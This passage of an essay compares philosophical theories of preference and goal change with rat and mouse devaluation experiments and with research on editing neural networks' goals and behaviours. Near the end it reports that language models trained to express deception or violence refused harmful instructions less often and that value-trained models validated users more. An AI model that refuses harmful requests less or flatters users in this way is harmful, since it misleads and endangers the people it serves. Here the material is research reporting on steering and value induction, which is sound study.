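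We cannot use Bradley's rule to choose among the three orders, because the restaurants are themselves the members of the partition. If she eats Chinese, the probability that she eats Chinese is 1, so the rule reduces to the statement that the new value of the Chinese restaurant equals itself. We have to supply all the new values before we can use the rule. Grüne-Yanoff regards this as a serious gap. His favourite lunch place has 23 items on its menu, and if he changes his mind about two of them, he wants to know what happens to his values for the rest.

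He defends Hansson's answer with a principle of conservatism, under which someone may keep a preference as long as it is consistent with her other preferences and she has no equally good or better reason to drop it. He gives three arguments for this principle. Working out a revision and carrying it through takes effort. Old preferences also preserve the results of past reasoning, even when a person has forgotten the reasons. And people need fairly stable preferences to make long-term plans and to remain recognisably themselves. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, point out that these arguments work best if preferences are real states of mind. If talk of preferences only describes behaviour, as some economists hold, it is hard to see what effort or loss revising them would involve.

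The arguments don't apply well to the delivery agent's choice of road. If the agent compares the roads afresh on every trip, it has no stored preference for the slow road. Its past reasoning in favour of that road also assumed that arriving today was worth only 2. Stability is a reason to keep particular plans, such as a booked charging slot, but not to go on preferring slow roads.

Conservatism can even give the wrong answer. Say that the direct test offered delivery tonight at an extra cost of 3, or delivery tomorrow at no extra cost. The agent's new choice shows that arriving today is now worth more than 3 to it. But the fast road becomes the better choice only if arriving today is worth more than 5:

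0.9v − 3 > 0.5v − 1, so v > 5

The smallest change that fits the test would therefore leave the agent on the slow road. If the value is 10, that prediction is wrong. The makers could check by raising the extra cost in the test until the agent refuses to accept it. With a value of 10, the agent would refuse once the cost passed 10.

Grüne-Yanoff accepts that Hansson's model has trouble with preferences that serve other preferences, and that it lacks Bradley's information about degrees. He also describes a case in which the full reversal is correct. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, whatever put the woman off one may be a reason to go off the other. Like the shared chef, a goal often gives the agent a single reason that bears on many comparisons.

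This suggests that an agent's ends should change as little as possible, while its preferences among means should change as much as the new end requires. Some logicians model preferences this way, deriving them from a separate list of priorities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice is choosing between two flats and cares more about price than neighbourhood. She believes that one is cheap and in a bad area, and that the other is in a good area, but she doesn't know its price, so she prefers the cheap one. If she came to care more about neighbourhood, her preference should reverse, and keeping it to minimise change would make no sense.

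A change of goal may also require changes to an agent's other ends. Dubois, Lorini and Prade observe in *A possibility theory-based approach to desire change* that wanting a thing and its contrary at once is not usually regarded as rational, so a new desire may force an agent to revise old ones. If the delivery agent had wanted to arrive tomorrow as an end in itself, the edit would have to weaken that desire or leave the agent in conflict.

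It is also unclear how to decide which change is smallest. If someone ranks four options from best to worst and then moves the best to the bottom, only one option has moved, but its order relative to the other three has reversed, so we can count one change or three. Grüne-Yanoff prefers to count the reversed pairs, because those are the judgements the person has to give up. A third method adds up the changes in value, and can rank the possible revisions differently from the other two. Engineers who score an edit by how little it disturbs a network must also choose a measure, and two reasonable measures may favour different edits.

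The count also depends on which comparisons the agent had made. Someone who has never compared Afghan with Chinese food has one fewer preference to protect, so she may have a single smallest revision in a case where someone with a complete ranking has several equally small ones. Nobody has a list of the comparisons a neural network has made, and the network may not store them at all.

### Choosing the partition in advance

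Bradley's rule can fit any change of preference. Grüne-Yanoff reports Bradley's result that, for any two states of mind, a general form of the rule leads from one to the other on some partition. The makers can therefore always describe what the agent did as a rational response to new values.

Suppose that after the edit the agent starts turning the radio off. If the partition is arriving today and not arriving today, the rule doesn't allow this, since both radio settings gain 4. But the makers could split each possibility by whether the radio is on, and say that arriving today in silence gained 9 and arriving today with music gained 8. On the slow road, silence would gain 4.5 and music 4, which puts silence ahead by 4.5 to 4.1. The sums would then match the agent's behaviour, but only because the makers chose the 9 to make them match. They could treat the miscounted parcels the same way,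 by saying that the agent has come to value miscounting.

The makers should therefore write down the partition before they look at the results. With two possibilities, the agent's choices depend on a single new number: how much more value arriving today gained than not arriving did. The makers can estimate this number from a few choices and use it to predict the others. A partition of four possibilities has three such numbers, and with enough numbers the makers could match every choice without predicting any.

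A partition can also be too coarse. The edit may really have made the agent want to arrive before six. If the agent supposes that it will arrive today by either road, it might then prefer the fast road because that gets it there earlier. Rigidity would fail on the two-part partition even though the agent had a new goal and was acting on it sensibly. The makers could redraw the partition around six o'clock, but they should test the new one on choices they didn't use to draw it.

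They would also need to fix the agent's beliefs beforehand. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) discusses the view that fixed tastes shared by everyone can explain all behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker used this approach to explain addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising by changes in prices and income. A sceptic could likewise attribute every change in the delivery agent's behaviour to new beliefs, so it helps to vary the agent's beliefs together with its goal.

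### When beliefs should change too

The rule holds probabilities fixed, but a new goal can give an agent good reasons to acquire new beliefs. One is that some information becomes worth having. Suppose that the agent thinks the fast road is equally likely to be clear or blocked, with a 0.9 or 0.3 chance of arriving today. When arriving today is worth 2, the slow road is better either way, so a traffic report would be useless. When it is worth 10, the agent without a report takes the slow road, worth 4, because the fast road averages only 3. With a report, it takes the fast road when clear, worth 6, and the slow road otherwise:

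0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5

The report is therefore worth 1, and the agent should look it up if doing so would reduce its payoff by less than 1. The edit gave the agent no evidence about traffic, but the new goal gives it a reason to look for some, and its beliefs about the road will then change because of what it learns from the report. If an edited agent became more confident in the fast road without looking anything up, that would be wishful thinking.

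Searching may also turn up options the agent had never considered. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, in *Preference Change*, note that most models of rational action define all possible states and actions in advance. Strohmaier and Messerli explain how Bradley relaxes this assumption. In his account, when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, its attitudes should stay the same supposing that one of the old possibilities is true. An agent that discovers a ferry may take it, but the discovery alone gives it no reason to change how it ranks the two roads.

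A change of attention is harder to classify. In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, Dietrich and List (2009) propose that preferences depend on which features of the options currently matter to the agent. In an illustration by Strohmaier and Messerli, a student called Paris is choosing a university course. Medicine has a great professor, physics has lots of mathematics and biology has neither. If both features matter to her, she puts medicine first. If the professor stops mattering, medicine drops level with biology, though her beliefs about the courses haven't changed. Similarly, an edit could make tolls stop mattering to the delivery agent. The agent would then pay them as readily as one in a hurry, even when it had plenty of time.

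The agent should also now expect to take the fast road. Bradley thinks no general rule fixes how confident it should be, because it might reconsider, find a better option or meet an obstacle. As its confidence rises, the news that it will take the fast road becomes less desirable, because its expected value already reflects that likelihood. Suppose it first puts the chance at 0.1. Its expected value is then 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.2, so the news is worth 1.8. Once it puts the chance at 0.95, its expected value is 5.9 and the news is worth only 0.1, although the fast road is still better than the slow one by 2. If the makers asked the agent how pleased it would be to hear that it was taking the fast road, they might mistake its mild answer for a weak preference.

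The agent's own preferences may also be evidence about other agents. In another of Bradley's examples, a man declines a trip to the seaside because his friends will want to go sailing, which he dislikes. He then hears that high waves are keeping boats ashore and is tempted to join his friends. But they have probably heard the same news and may no longer want to go, so he stays at home. The agent can reason similarly if it knows that the makers have edited a whole fleet of vans. The other vans now have the same reason to take the fast road, so it may expect a traffic jam. If that brings its chance of arriving today by the fast road below 0.7, it should stay on the slow road.

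## What happens when an animal's desire is changed

Few people doubt that a hungry rat wants food, and psychologists have long known how to make it stop wanting a particular food. Decision theory describes how widely a change of desire should affect behaviour, and experiments on animals can show how widely and how quickly it does.

### Putting a rat off its food

The main method is outcome devaluation, in which experimenters make an animal want a reward less and then test whether it still works for that reward. Adams and Dickinson first used illness to do this in 1981. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the design.

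1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. Some of the rats then ate pellets and received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several such pairings they ate fewer pellets. The other rats also had pellets and illness, but at separate times, so they had no reason to connect the two.
3. All the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

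The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed the lever less than the others. The lever delivered no pellets during the test, so they couldn't have learned then that pressing now led to food they disliked. They must have combined what they already knew about the lever with their new dislike of the pellets. Any rat presses less once a lever stops delivering food, so the evidence is the difference between the two groups.

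To test whether devaluing a food just makes rats listless or wary of the whole apparatus, Colwill and Rescorla taught each rat two actions that earned different foods, then devalued only one of the foods. The rats did less of the action that had earned the devalued food and carried on with the other. If they had been listless or wary, they should have done less of both.

*A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* (2019) describes a version without illness. Each rat had an hour to eat as much as it wanted from 15 grams of either grain or sucrose pellets. It then had ten minutes with both actions available and neither rewarded. The researchers later repeated the test with the other food, so a rat's preference for one action could not explain the result. They also offered the rats both foods after the test and measured how much they ate, to confirm that the rats had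 tired of the one they had eaten beforehand.

The psychologist Robert Rescorla (1996), in *Response-outcome associations remain functional through interference treatments*, notes that the selective effect appears even if, before the test, the action has stopped producing food or started producing a different food. The rat apparently still knows which food the action used to produce, and through that knowledge a change in its desire for the food can still affect the action.

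Both sides of the philosophical dispute can claim some support from these results. The rat loses its desire for one food and keeps its desire for the other, as a Humean would expect. Losing that desire also changes what the rat does to get the first food, although nobody has retrained the action, and a holist would expect this.

### Habits

With enough practice, an action can become a habit, which psychologists define as an action that a familiar situation triggers whether or not the animal still wants the result. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats learned which of two levers to press for sucrose pellets in response to each of two signals. The researchers then used lithium chloride to give some of the rats an aversion to the pellets. When the levers delivered no pellets, these rats still chose the correct one and pressed it about as often as the others did. They pressed less than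 the others only when the levers delivered pellets again, which showed that they did dislike the pellets.

An animal can even act on a new dislike in one way but not in another. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* (2013) reports that some rats previously given amphetamine kept pressing a lever for a food they had come to dislike. But rats with the aversion visited the food tray at 39 per cent of their earlier rate, whether or not they had received amphetamine, compared with 109 per cent for rats without the aversion. Someone who watched only the lever would have concluded that the amphetamine-treated rats still wanted the food. Philosophers describe a similar inconsistency in people.

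Psychologists disagree about how much practice turns an action into a habit. *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (Rescorla and Colwill, 1985) reported that animals with long practice still responded less for a reward that had lost its value. In the same year, Dickinson argued that the amount of practice matters less than whether the animal still notices that working harder brings more food. A well-trained rat presses a lever so steadily that it rarely finds out what happens when it presses less. Dickinson's explanation also fits the finding that habits can form after little training if experimenters make the rate of reward depend only slightly on the rate of pressing.

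Holists can accept habits without much difficulty. They claim that a goal affects the choices it guides, and it no longer guides a habit. But this makes their view harder to test, because an unchanged action could mean either that the desire did not change or that the action had become a habit. To tell which, an experimenter needs separate evidence about the action, such as whether it responded to earlier changes in the animal's desires.

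### When the rat has to taste the food again

Even an action that is not a habit may take time to change. Balleine and Dickinson found this when they changed the rats' needs instead of the food. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995) confirmed that a rat trained to press a lever while hungry presses just as much when it is well fed, if the lever is tested without pellets. It presses less only if it has eaten the pellets while well fed at some point between training and the test.

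Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, explain that rats trained while well fed do not immediately press a lever more when they become hungry. They also describe hungry rats that learned to earn pellets with one action and a sugar solution with another. When these rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, they worked harder for the solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty.

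*Motivational control of goal-directed action* (1994) proposes that an animal has to learn how much a food is worth to it in a given bodily state by consuming the food in that state. Psychologists call this incentive learning. Until the animal has learned the new value, it acts on one it learned earlier, because a bodily need does not directly set the value that guides an action.

To study the delay, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, first for water and then in a single session for sucrose solution. Half the rats received lithium chloride immediately after the sucrose session. The other half received it six hours later, when it should not have put them off the sucrose. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats treated immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first action just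 as much.

In a second experiment, all 16 rats received the injection immediately. Half then tasted the sucrose again, with the chain and lever removed, while the others had water. In the next test, the rats that had tasted the sucrose performed the first action less, but tasting it made no further difference to the second. The aversion could therefore affect the first action only after the rats had experienced the sucrose as unpleasant.

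These experiments also help to explain a conflict in the evidence. Robert Rescorla had found that a single bout of illness was enough to reduce an action, with no second tasting. His rats could take the food without first pushing a panel, so pressing the lever was the last thing they did before reaching it. In Balleine and Dickinson's earlier experiments, the rats had to push a panel after pressing the lever. When Balleine, Dickinson and other colleagues later removed the panel, a change of need affected lever pressing directly.

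Balleine and colleagues suggest that the last action changes sooner because the sight of a lever so close to the food excites the rat by association, and this excitement disappears as soon as the food loses its appeal. Earlier actions depend on the value the rat has learned by tasting the food. The researchers also consider a simpler explanation, that the last action is linked to the food's most noticeable features and illness spoils those features first. Some evidence from brain damage favours two separate processes. Damage to one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, stops food cues from invigorating actions but leaves rats sensitive to devaluation, and damage to another part has the opposite effect.

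The well-fed rat that keeps pressing is a debatable counterexample to holism. If its desire for the pellets has already weakened, a desire can change without affecting the action that serves it. If the desire is the learned value of the pellets, it hasn't changed yet, and the experimenters have altered only a need that would normally lead to a change of desire. The second description fits better, because the pressing changes once the learned value does. But it also means we can't assume that changing an animal's need immediately changes the corresponding desire.

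### A sudden appetite for salt

Some responses to a new need can occur before the animal tastes anything. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats that when a metal lever appeared and a sound played, a solution about three times as salty as seawater would soon flow into their mouths. The rats found the solution disgusting and learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever signalled sugar solution, and a third signalled nothing.

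After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt. The rats approached it the first time they saw it that day, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any previous day, although the solution had always tasted disgusting to them. They treated the other two levers much as before, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more inclined to chew metal. When their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its appeal, although again they had not tasted such a strong solution in the meantime.

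Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from an earlier model. If we leave out rewards expected later, it becomes

pull of the cue = learned value + log κ

Here κ (kappa) represents the animal's present state. When the rat learned about the cue, κ was 1 and its natural logarithm was 0. With invented numbers, a cue with a learned value of −2 would repel the rat with a strength of 2 in that state. If a lack of sodium raised κ to 100, whose natural logarithm is about 4.6, the cue would attract the rat with a strength of 2.6, and the rat would approach. The rat needs no new experience because the formula combines its memory with its present state each time the cue appears. But κ has to rise for salt and stay the same for sugar, and the formula doesn't explain how the brain does this.

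Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier experiments in which rats newly short of sodium did not work for salt until they had tasted it in that state. The contrast suggests that the attraction of a cue can update at once, while the value behind a deliberate action updates only after the animal has experienced the outcome in its new state. However, gnawing the lever could not get the rats any salt, because the solution had always flowed into their mouths whatever they did. By the definitions used here, the fastest response to the new appetite was a structured side effect, since it was orderly and specific to salt but did not improve the rats' chance of getting any.

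Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) states that, as far as its authors know, no other food can be either punishing or rewarding depending on the body's state. Such dramatic, instant reversals may therefore be rare.

### Switching on hunger

Neuroscientists can also directly manipulate the brain cells that normally respond to hunger. AgRP neurons, in the hypothalamus at the base of the brain, become more active when the body is short of energy. Stimulating them makes well-fed mice eat voraciously and work for food, while suppressing them reduces eating. Siemian et al. (2021) found that stimulating these neurons also made fed mice perform a sequence of actions that had earned them food when their food was restricted. This is consistent with incentive learning, because the mice had already learned what the food was worth to them when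 hungry.

The effects extend beyond eating. *AGRP neurons modulate fasting-induced anxiolytic effects* (2019) tested mice in an open arena and on a raised maze, two standard anxiety tests that measure how much mice avoid exposed places. Activating AGRP neurons made fed mice less anxious. *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* (2025) found that increasing or decreasing the neurons' activity also changed how mice explored an unfamiliar object.

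The 2019 experiments on anxiety suggest that these changes are part of hunger and not just a disturbance caused by stimulating the brain. Mice that had gone without food for 24 hours were also less anxious than fed mice, so natural hunger has the same effect as stimulation. When the researchers silenced the neurons in fasting mice, fasting reduced anxiety less. A disturbance caused only by artificial stimulation would not explain this second result.

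In *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019) compared the same mice when fed, after 18 hours without food, and after 48 hours without food. They also tested the mice when fed but with the neurons stimulated, either during the test or for 20 minutes beforehand. They gave each male 20 minutes with a receptive female and scored his behaviour second by second. When food was available, hungrier males spent less time mating, and males undergoing stimulation spent the least.

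When the researchers then took the food away, the hungry males spent about as much time mating as fed ones, whether their hunger was natural or artificial. The researchers had expected them to keep looking for food. But this is what a coherent change should produce, because hunger gives a mouse a reason to give up mating only when there is food to eat. A simple tendency to eat whenever food is in sight would produce the same pattern, though, because a mouse that is busy eating has less time to mate.

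Artificial hunger also exaggerated some effects of real hunger and left out others. Stimulation disrupted the usual order of the males' behaviour more than fasting did, perhaps because AgRP neurons normally become less active when food is present and the experimenters kept them firing. Going 48 hours without food made females less receptive to males, but stimulation did not. Fasting also lowers blood sugar and raises stress hormones, among many other changes.

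Even a real effect of hunger may not be caused by the desire for food. *NPY-mediated synaptic plasticity in the extended amygdala prioritizes feeding during starvation* (2024) explains that less fear is useful to a starving animal because it may have to look for food in dangerous places. But a mouse doesn't need to work this out to become less afraid. AgRP neurons influence different behaviours through connections to different parts of the brain, so they may reduce fear directly rather than through the desire for food. If so, stimulating these neurons and going without food are both fat-handed ways to change that desire, because they also change fear by a separate route.

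The mouse's remaining fear still affects its decisions. *Toggling between food-seeking and self-preservation behaviors via hypothalamic response networks* reports that mice sought and ate less food when a predator was present, depending on how great the threat was, and that greater need made them seek more food despite the threat. This looks like a trade-off between two goals, but another effect of hunger is harder to explain that way. *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* (2025) found that hunger, acting through AgRP neurons, makes some female mice attack pups. The attacks don't seem to be a way of getting a meal, because contact with pups made AgRP neurons more active, whereas food cues quieten them. The aggression may still have some evolutionary use in times of scarcity.

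### Breadth and speed

In animals too, how widely behaviour changes is a poor guide to whether a desire has really changed. When a rat stops pressing for pellets but still pulls a chain for sugar water, its desire for pellets has really changed, even though the effects are narrow. Stimulating AgRP neurons has much wider effects, but some of these probably occur because evolution has linked hunger to fear and aggression. The animal evidence therefore supports the limited form of holism, on which a changed desire alters the actions that depend on it, but not the idea that it must alter most of what the animal does.

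Reducing an animal's desire for a food can leave even some behaviours connected with that food unchanged. Sommer, Münster and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Motivational Downshifts on Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Rats*, found that devaluing a food made rats press levers much less overall and visit the food tray less often. Yet a signal associated with a particular food still steered them towards the lever that had earned that food, as strongly as before.

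The speed at which behaviour changes varies just as much, so the timing of a test matters. An experimenter who fed a hungry rat until it was full, then tested it that afternoon on a lever that gave no food, might see no change, but find a clear one after letting the rat eat a few pellets while full. The first result would be weak evidence that the rat's desire could not change, and the second would not show that the desire had changed before the rat ate the pellets. It would be better to test the rat before and after it eats the pellets, and to compare it with a rat that has eaten the same pellets but is still hungry.

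## What edits to neural networks have changed

Researchers can change a single number in a neural network, which is far more precise than stimulating a mouse's hunger cells. Some of their clearest results come from small networks that find their way around a grid, where an edit can alter little besides the route. A language model can change in thousands of ways after an edit, so it provides better evidence of how far changes spread.

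### Cheese in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right. They examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top right split at a fork. Using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, they predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps. They concluded that the network had more than one goal, and that the layout of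 the maze affected which one it pursued.

They then looked inside the network for the goal of reaching the cheese. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels, and each position in a grid corresponds to an area of the maze. The researchers looked at pictures of these channels and found 11 that were active wherever the cheese was. To check this, they replaced the activations in those channels with ones from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the route mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

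When researchers set one of the 32,768 activations at a layer to 5.5, in channel 55, the network often went to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. They scored each edit by the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the path to a chosen square, so a two-step path with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would score 0.6. Across all the squares the network could reach in 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in other ways. It was harder to send the network to squares far from its usual route to the top right.

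Researchers made a "cheese vector" for a maze-solving network by recording its activations at the start of a maze with the cheese present, then without it, and subtracting the second set from the first. In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector from the network's activations made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork, but adding the vector made no difference.

Mini and colleagues describe these edits as steering the network's goals, but the edits may instead have changed where the network took the cheese to be. In a maze, someone who wants cheese but sees none behaves just like someone who no longer wants it. Their analysis suggests this explanation, since subtracting the vector often had the same effect as preventing the network from perceiving cheese at that spot. It would also explain why adding the vector did nothing, since the network already registered the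 cheese and registering it again would change little. A stronger desire for cheese should have drawn the network away from the corner more often. The edit to channel 55 seems to have made the network register cheese in a part of the maze where there was none. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese far from the top right, the network ignored that location, as it often did when real cheese was there.

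In defence of the goal reading, a network this small may not keep goals and beliefs apart. Its later layers may head for whatever place the channels mark, in which case the mark functions partly as a belief and partly as a goal. It could help to make the vector with cheese on the left of a maze and subtract it when the cheese is on the right. The network should neglect the cheese there too if subtraction weakens its goal of reaching cheese, but should go to it as usual if subtraction only stops it detecting cheese on the left. Mini and colleagues report that a vector from one maze can work in another, but this favours the goal reading only if the cheese was in different places.

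Another of their results gives some support to the modular view of goals. They made a second vector that drew the network further into the top-right corner. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once, although they had expected the two vectors to interfere with each other. The experiment provides little evidence about holism, though, because a network that only walks through mazes has few other choices for a new goal to affect.

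### A new plan for the same goal

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Planning ahead helps, because the player can't pull a box and one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error. Its designers had not given it a separate component for predicting the effects of its moves.

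The researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a single property from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict that this would never happen. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets, as a plan would. The plan also improved with time. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five moves, the arrows matched its later behaviour more and more closely. In some examples, the arrows first showed an obvious route that wouldn't work, then a longer one that would.

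To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built 400 puzzles that each offered a short and a long route. In 200 of them the routes were for walking to the boxes, and in the other 200 they were for pushing a box. The researchers designed 25 puzzles of each type and produced the rest by rotating and reflecting them. Normally the agent chose the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on that route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to one square at the start of the long route. They counted the edit as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route.

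The edit succeeded in 90 to 99 per cent of the puzzles about the agent's own route, depending on the layer, and in 56 to 81 per cent of the puzzles about a box's route. Random vectors of a similar size succeeded in 28 to 34 per cent and 4 to 32 per cent respectively. The standard deviation across five sets of random vectors was as high as 38 percentage points, so some sets must have worked fairly often. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it.

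The changes on squares that nobody had edited are more interesting for the holist. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the agent's plan four moves into the game followed the long route, even though the researchers had marked only that route's first square. The agent had apparently filled in the remaining steps, as Bratman says people must do with their plans. This is a coherent change, because an agent that has ruled out the short route and still wants to solve the puzzle has a reason to work out the long one. However, the researchers don't report how often the plan re-formed this way. They also added the "never" vectors again at every move, so the agent had little chance to go back to its old plan.

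The edit changed the agent's plan but not its goal. The agent still put all four boxes on their targets, and the researchers would have counted a failure if it hadn't. The makers of the delivery agent could similarly make it rule out the back roads. It would then take the ring road without giving any more priority than before to arriving today. An edit to the Sokoban agent's goal would have to make it pursue a different result, such as leaving one target empty, and this should change which boxes it pushes as well as how it gets to them. The experiment still shows that a trained network can contain something that works like a plan, even though nobody designed a part for planning.

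### Steering 67 behaviours

The side effects that Ong and colleagues found in language models are harder to interpret. They used three small models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 96 prompts, from "Book me a flight" to a complaint from a customer whose app had crashed for the third time. The 67 behaviours included taking the initiative, using analogies, admitting uncertainty and giving minimal answers, and the researchers could reliably steer about 50 of them in each model.

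For each steered behaviour and prompt, they tried five strengths of steering and collected four replies at each. They then fitted a straight line to each set of scores from the separate judge model, which mostly ran from 1 to 4, and measured how much the fitted score changed from one end of the range of strengths to the other. For instance, if steering towards initiative raised the fitted score for giving examples from 1.5 to 2.4, the side effect would be 0.9. The experiment took about 128,000 replies per model.

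Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs the researchers tested showed a significant side effect. Random directions had almost no effect, although this check was small and used only one random seed. The axis from elaborate to terse accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in side effects. It doesn't seem to come just from the way the judge scored replies, because no single axis accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation among replies from unsteered models. Length doesn't fully explain it either, as it accounted for at most 19 per cent of the side effects. About half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed the axis from the data.

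The effects also differed depending on which behaviour of a pair the researchers steered. In 18 to 26 per cent of the pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it admit uncertainty more, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough.

The opposite signs in these patterns may be compatible with the models choosing means to a new end. A woman who takes up running buys expensive shoes, but if she came to care mainly about keeping the shoes in good condition, she would run less. Wanting the means for its own sake may give her a reason to avoid the end it once served. Similarly, a thorough assistant has a reason to mention what it doesn't know. It is less clear why an assistant that wants to admit uncertainty would be less thorough, though it might prefer a quick "I'm not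 sure" to finding out.

Means-end reasoning is a worse explanation of the single axis, since different goals usually call for different means. One of the largest effects came from steering Gemma-3-4B to explain policies clearly, which raised its initiative score by 1.09 points. An assistant that wants to explain a refund policy clearly has no obvious reason to take more initiative when someone asks it to repair some code. A holist could reply that a longer answer serves many goals an assistant might have, such as explaining clearly and giving examples, but this doesn't obviously explain the increase in initiative.

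The size of the effects also counts against this explanation. In decision theory, how much more an agent values a means depends on how much it helps with the end the agent is pursuing. In these models, which behaviour was affected explained 34 to 49 per cent of the variation in the size of side effects, while which behaviour was steered explained only 5 to 15 per cent. Some behaviours seem to change easily whatever the researchers steer.

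Ong and colleagues could forecast the direction of many side effects without steering the model. They recorded its activations on ordinary text and learned from them how a change at one layer usually affects a later one. Among the 10 per cent of side effects they forecast to be largest, they correctly predicted whether steering would strengthen or weaken the behaviour 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. They did this without checking whether the model believes that one behaviour would help with another. The model may still have such beliefs, just as a commuter has beliefs about trains even if we can predict when she'll leave home without knowing them, but a predictable side effect needn't come from such a belief.

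A better test of means-end reasoning would be whether side effects depend on the situation. An assistant that wants to be helpful should elaborate for a confused beginner and be brief with someone in a hurry. The experiment wasn't precise enough to show this. In Gemma-3-4B, the part of each side effect that was specific to one kind of prompt was only weakly repeatable, with a correlation of 0.28 between two halves of the data. The scoring may also be unreliable. A second language model largely agreed with the one used as the judge, but when one of the researchers rated replies for 15 behaviours without seeing the scores, the judge's ranking met the standard they had set in only four cases.

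### Training a model to express a value

Values such as honesty and fairness are closer to goals than analogies and minimal answers are. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, trained eight versions of three open-weight models to express each of 15 values. For each value, they selected pairs of replies in which only one reply expressed it, and trained the model to prefer that reply. The pairs came from existing collections that developers use to train models on people's preferences. In their main experiments, they also instructed the model to express the value.

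On average, Mistral-Instruct expressed the chosen value in 2.8 per cent of its replies to begin with, 4.5 per cent after training alone, 42.9 per cent with the instruction alone and 48.8 per cent with both. The main results for models like Mistral-Instruct therefore come largely from the instruction and partly from a goal edit, if training in a value is one. For models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, the instruction had little effect by itself, and training mattered more.

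The researchers then asked the models to write about 212 political issues and recorded the values in the replies. Related values often appeared together. Models trained for creativity also expressed innovation, those trained for justice expressed fairness, and those trained for honesty expressed respect and transparency. Some of these results are hardly side effects, since valuing justice normally involves valuing fairness.

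Training in negative values had odder results. After training for deception, models that had not learned to follow instructions expressed deception most often, followed by accuracy. Models that had learned to follow instructions most often expressed transparency and accountability, and deception wasn't among their top five values. After training for violence, these instruction-following models most often expressed respect and understanding. Arora and colleagues think that earlier safety training took precedence. They list only the most common values after training, so we can't tell whether training for deception made the models more transparent than before. Violence also had only 637 training pairs, far fewer than most values, while empathy had more than 66,000.

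In another test, however, models trained for deception or violence refused harmful instructions less often than the original models did, while those trained for empathy, honesty or legality refused more often. Valuing legality is a good reason to refuse to help with a crime, so this looks like a coherent change. But training for creativity reduced refusals even more than training for violence or deception did. Creativity gives a model no obvious reason to help a criminal, unless it treats the instructions as a request for fiction, and the refusal rate doesn't show whether that happened.

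Training for any of the 15 values also made the models sound more human in some ways. In a test of 14 kinds of human-like language, all the trained models expressed more empathy and validated the user more often, for example by telling people that their feelings made sense. Mistral-Instruct, when trained for humour, more often claimed to have a physical body. But all the trained models expressed desires of their own less often than the originals, which had done so frequently. Scores in school mathematics and general knowledge barely changed, so the training had not simply damaged the models.

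The extra validation is hard to explain as a consequence of each value. Empathy might give a model a reason to validate the user, but respect for the law doesn't. A cause shared by all the training runs is more likely. All the training pairs came from the same four collections, in which empathy is one of the most common values, so a model could have learned empathy while being trained on privacy or legality. The researchers compared each trained model with the original, which can't separate the effect of the value from the effect of further training on this kind of material. Comparing each one with a model trained on a random sample of the same pairs would help separate the two effects.

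### Orderly changes without reasons

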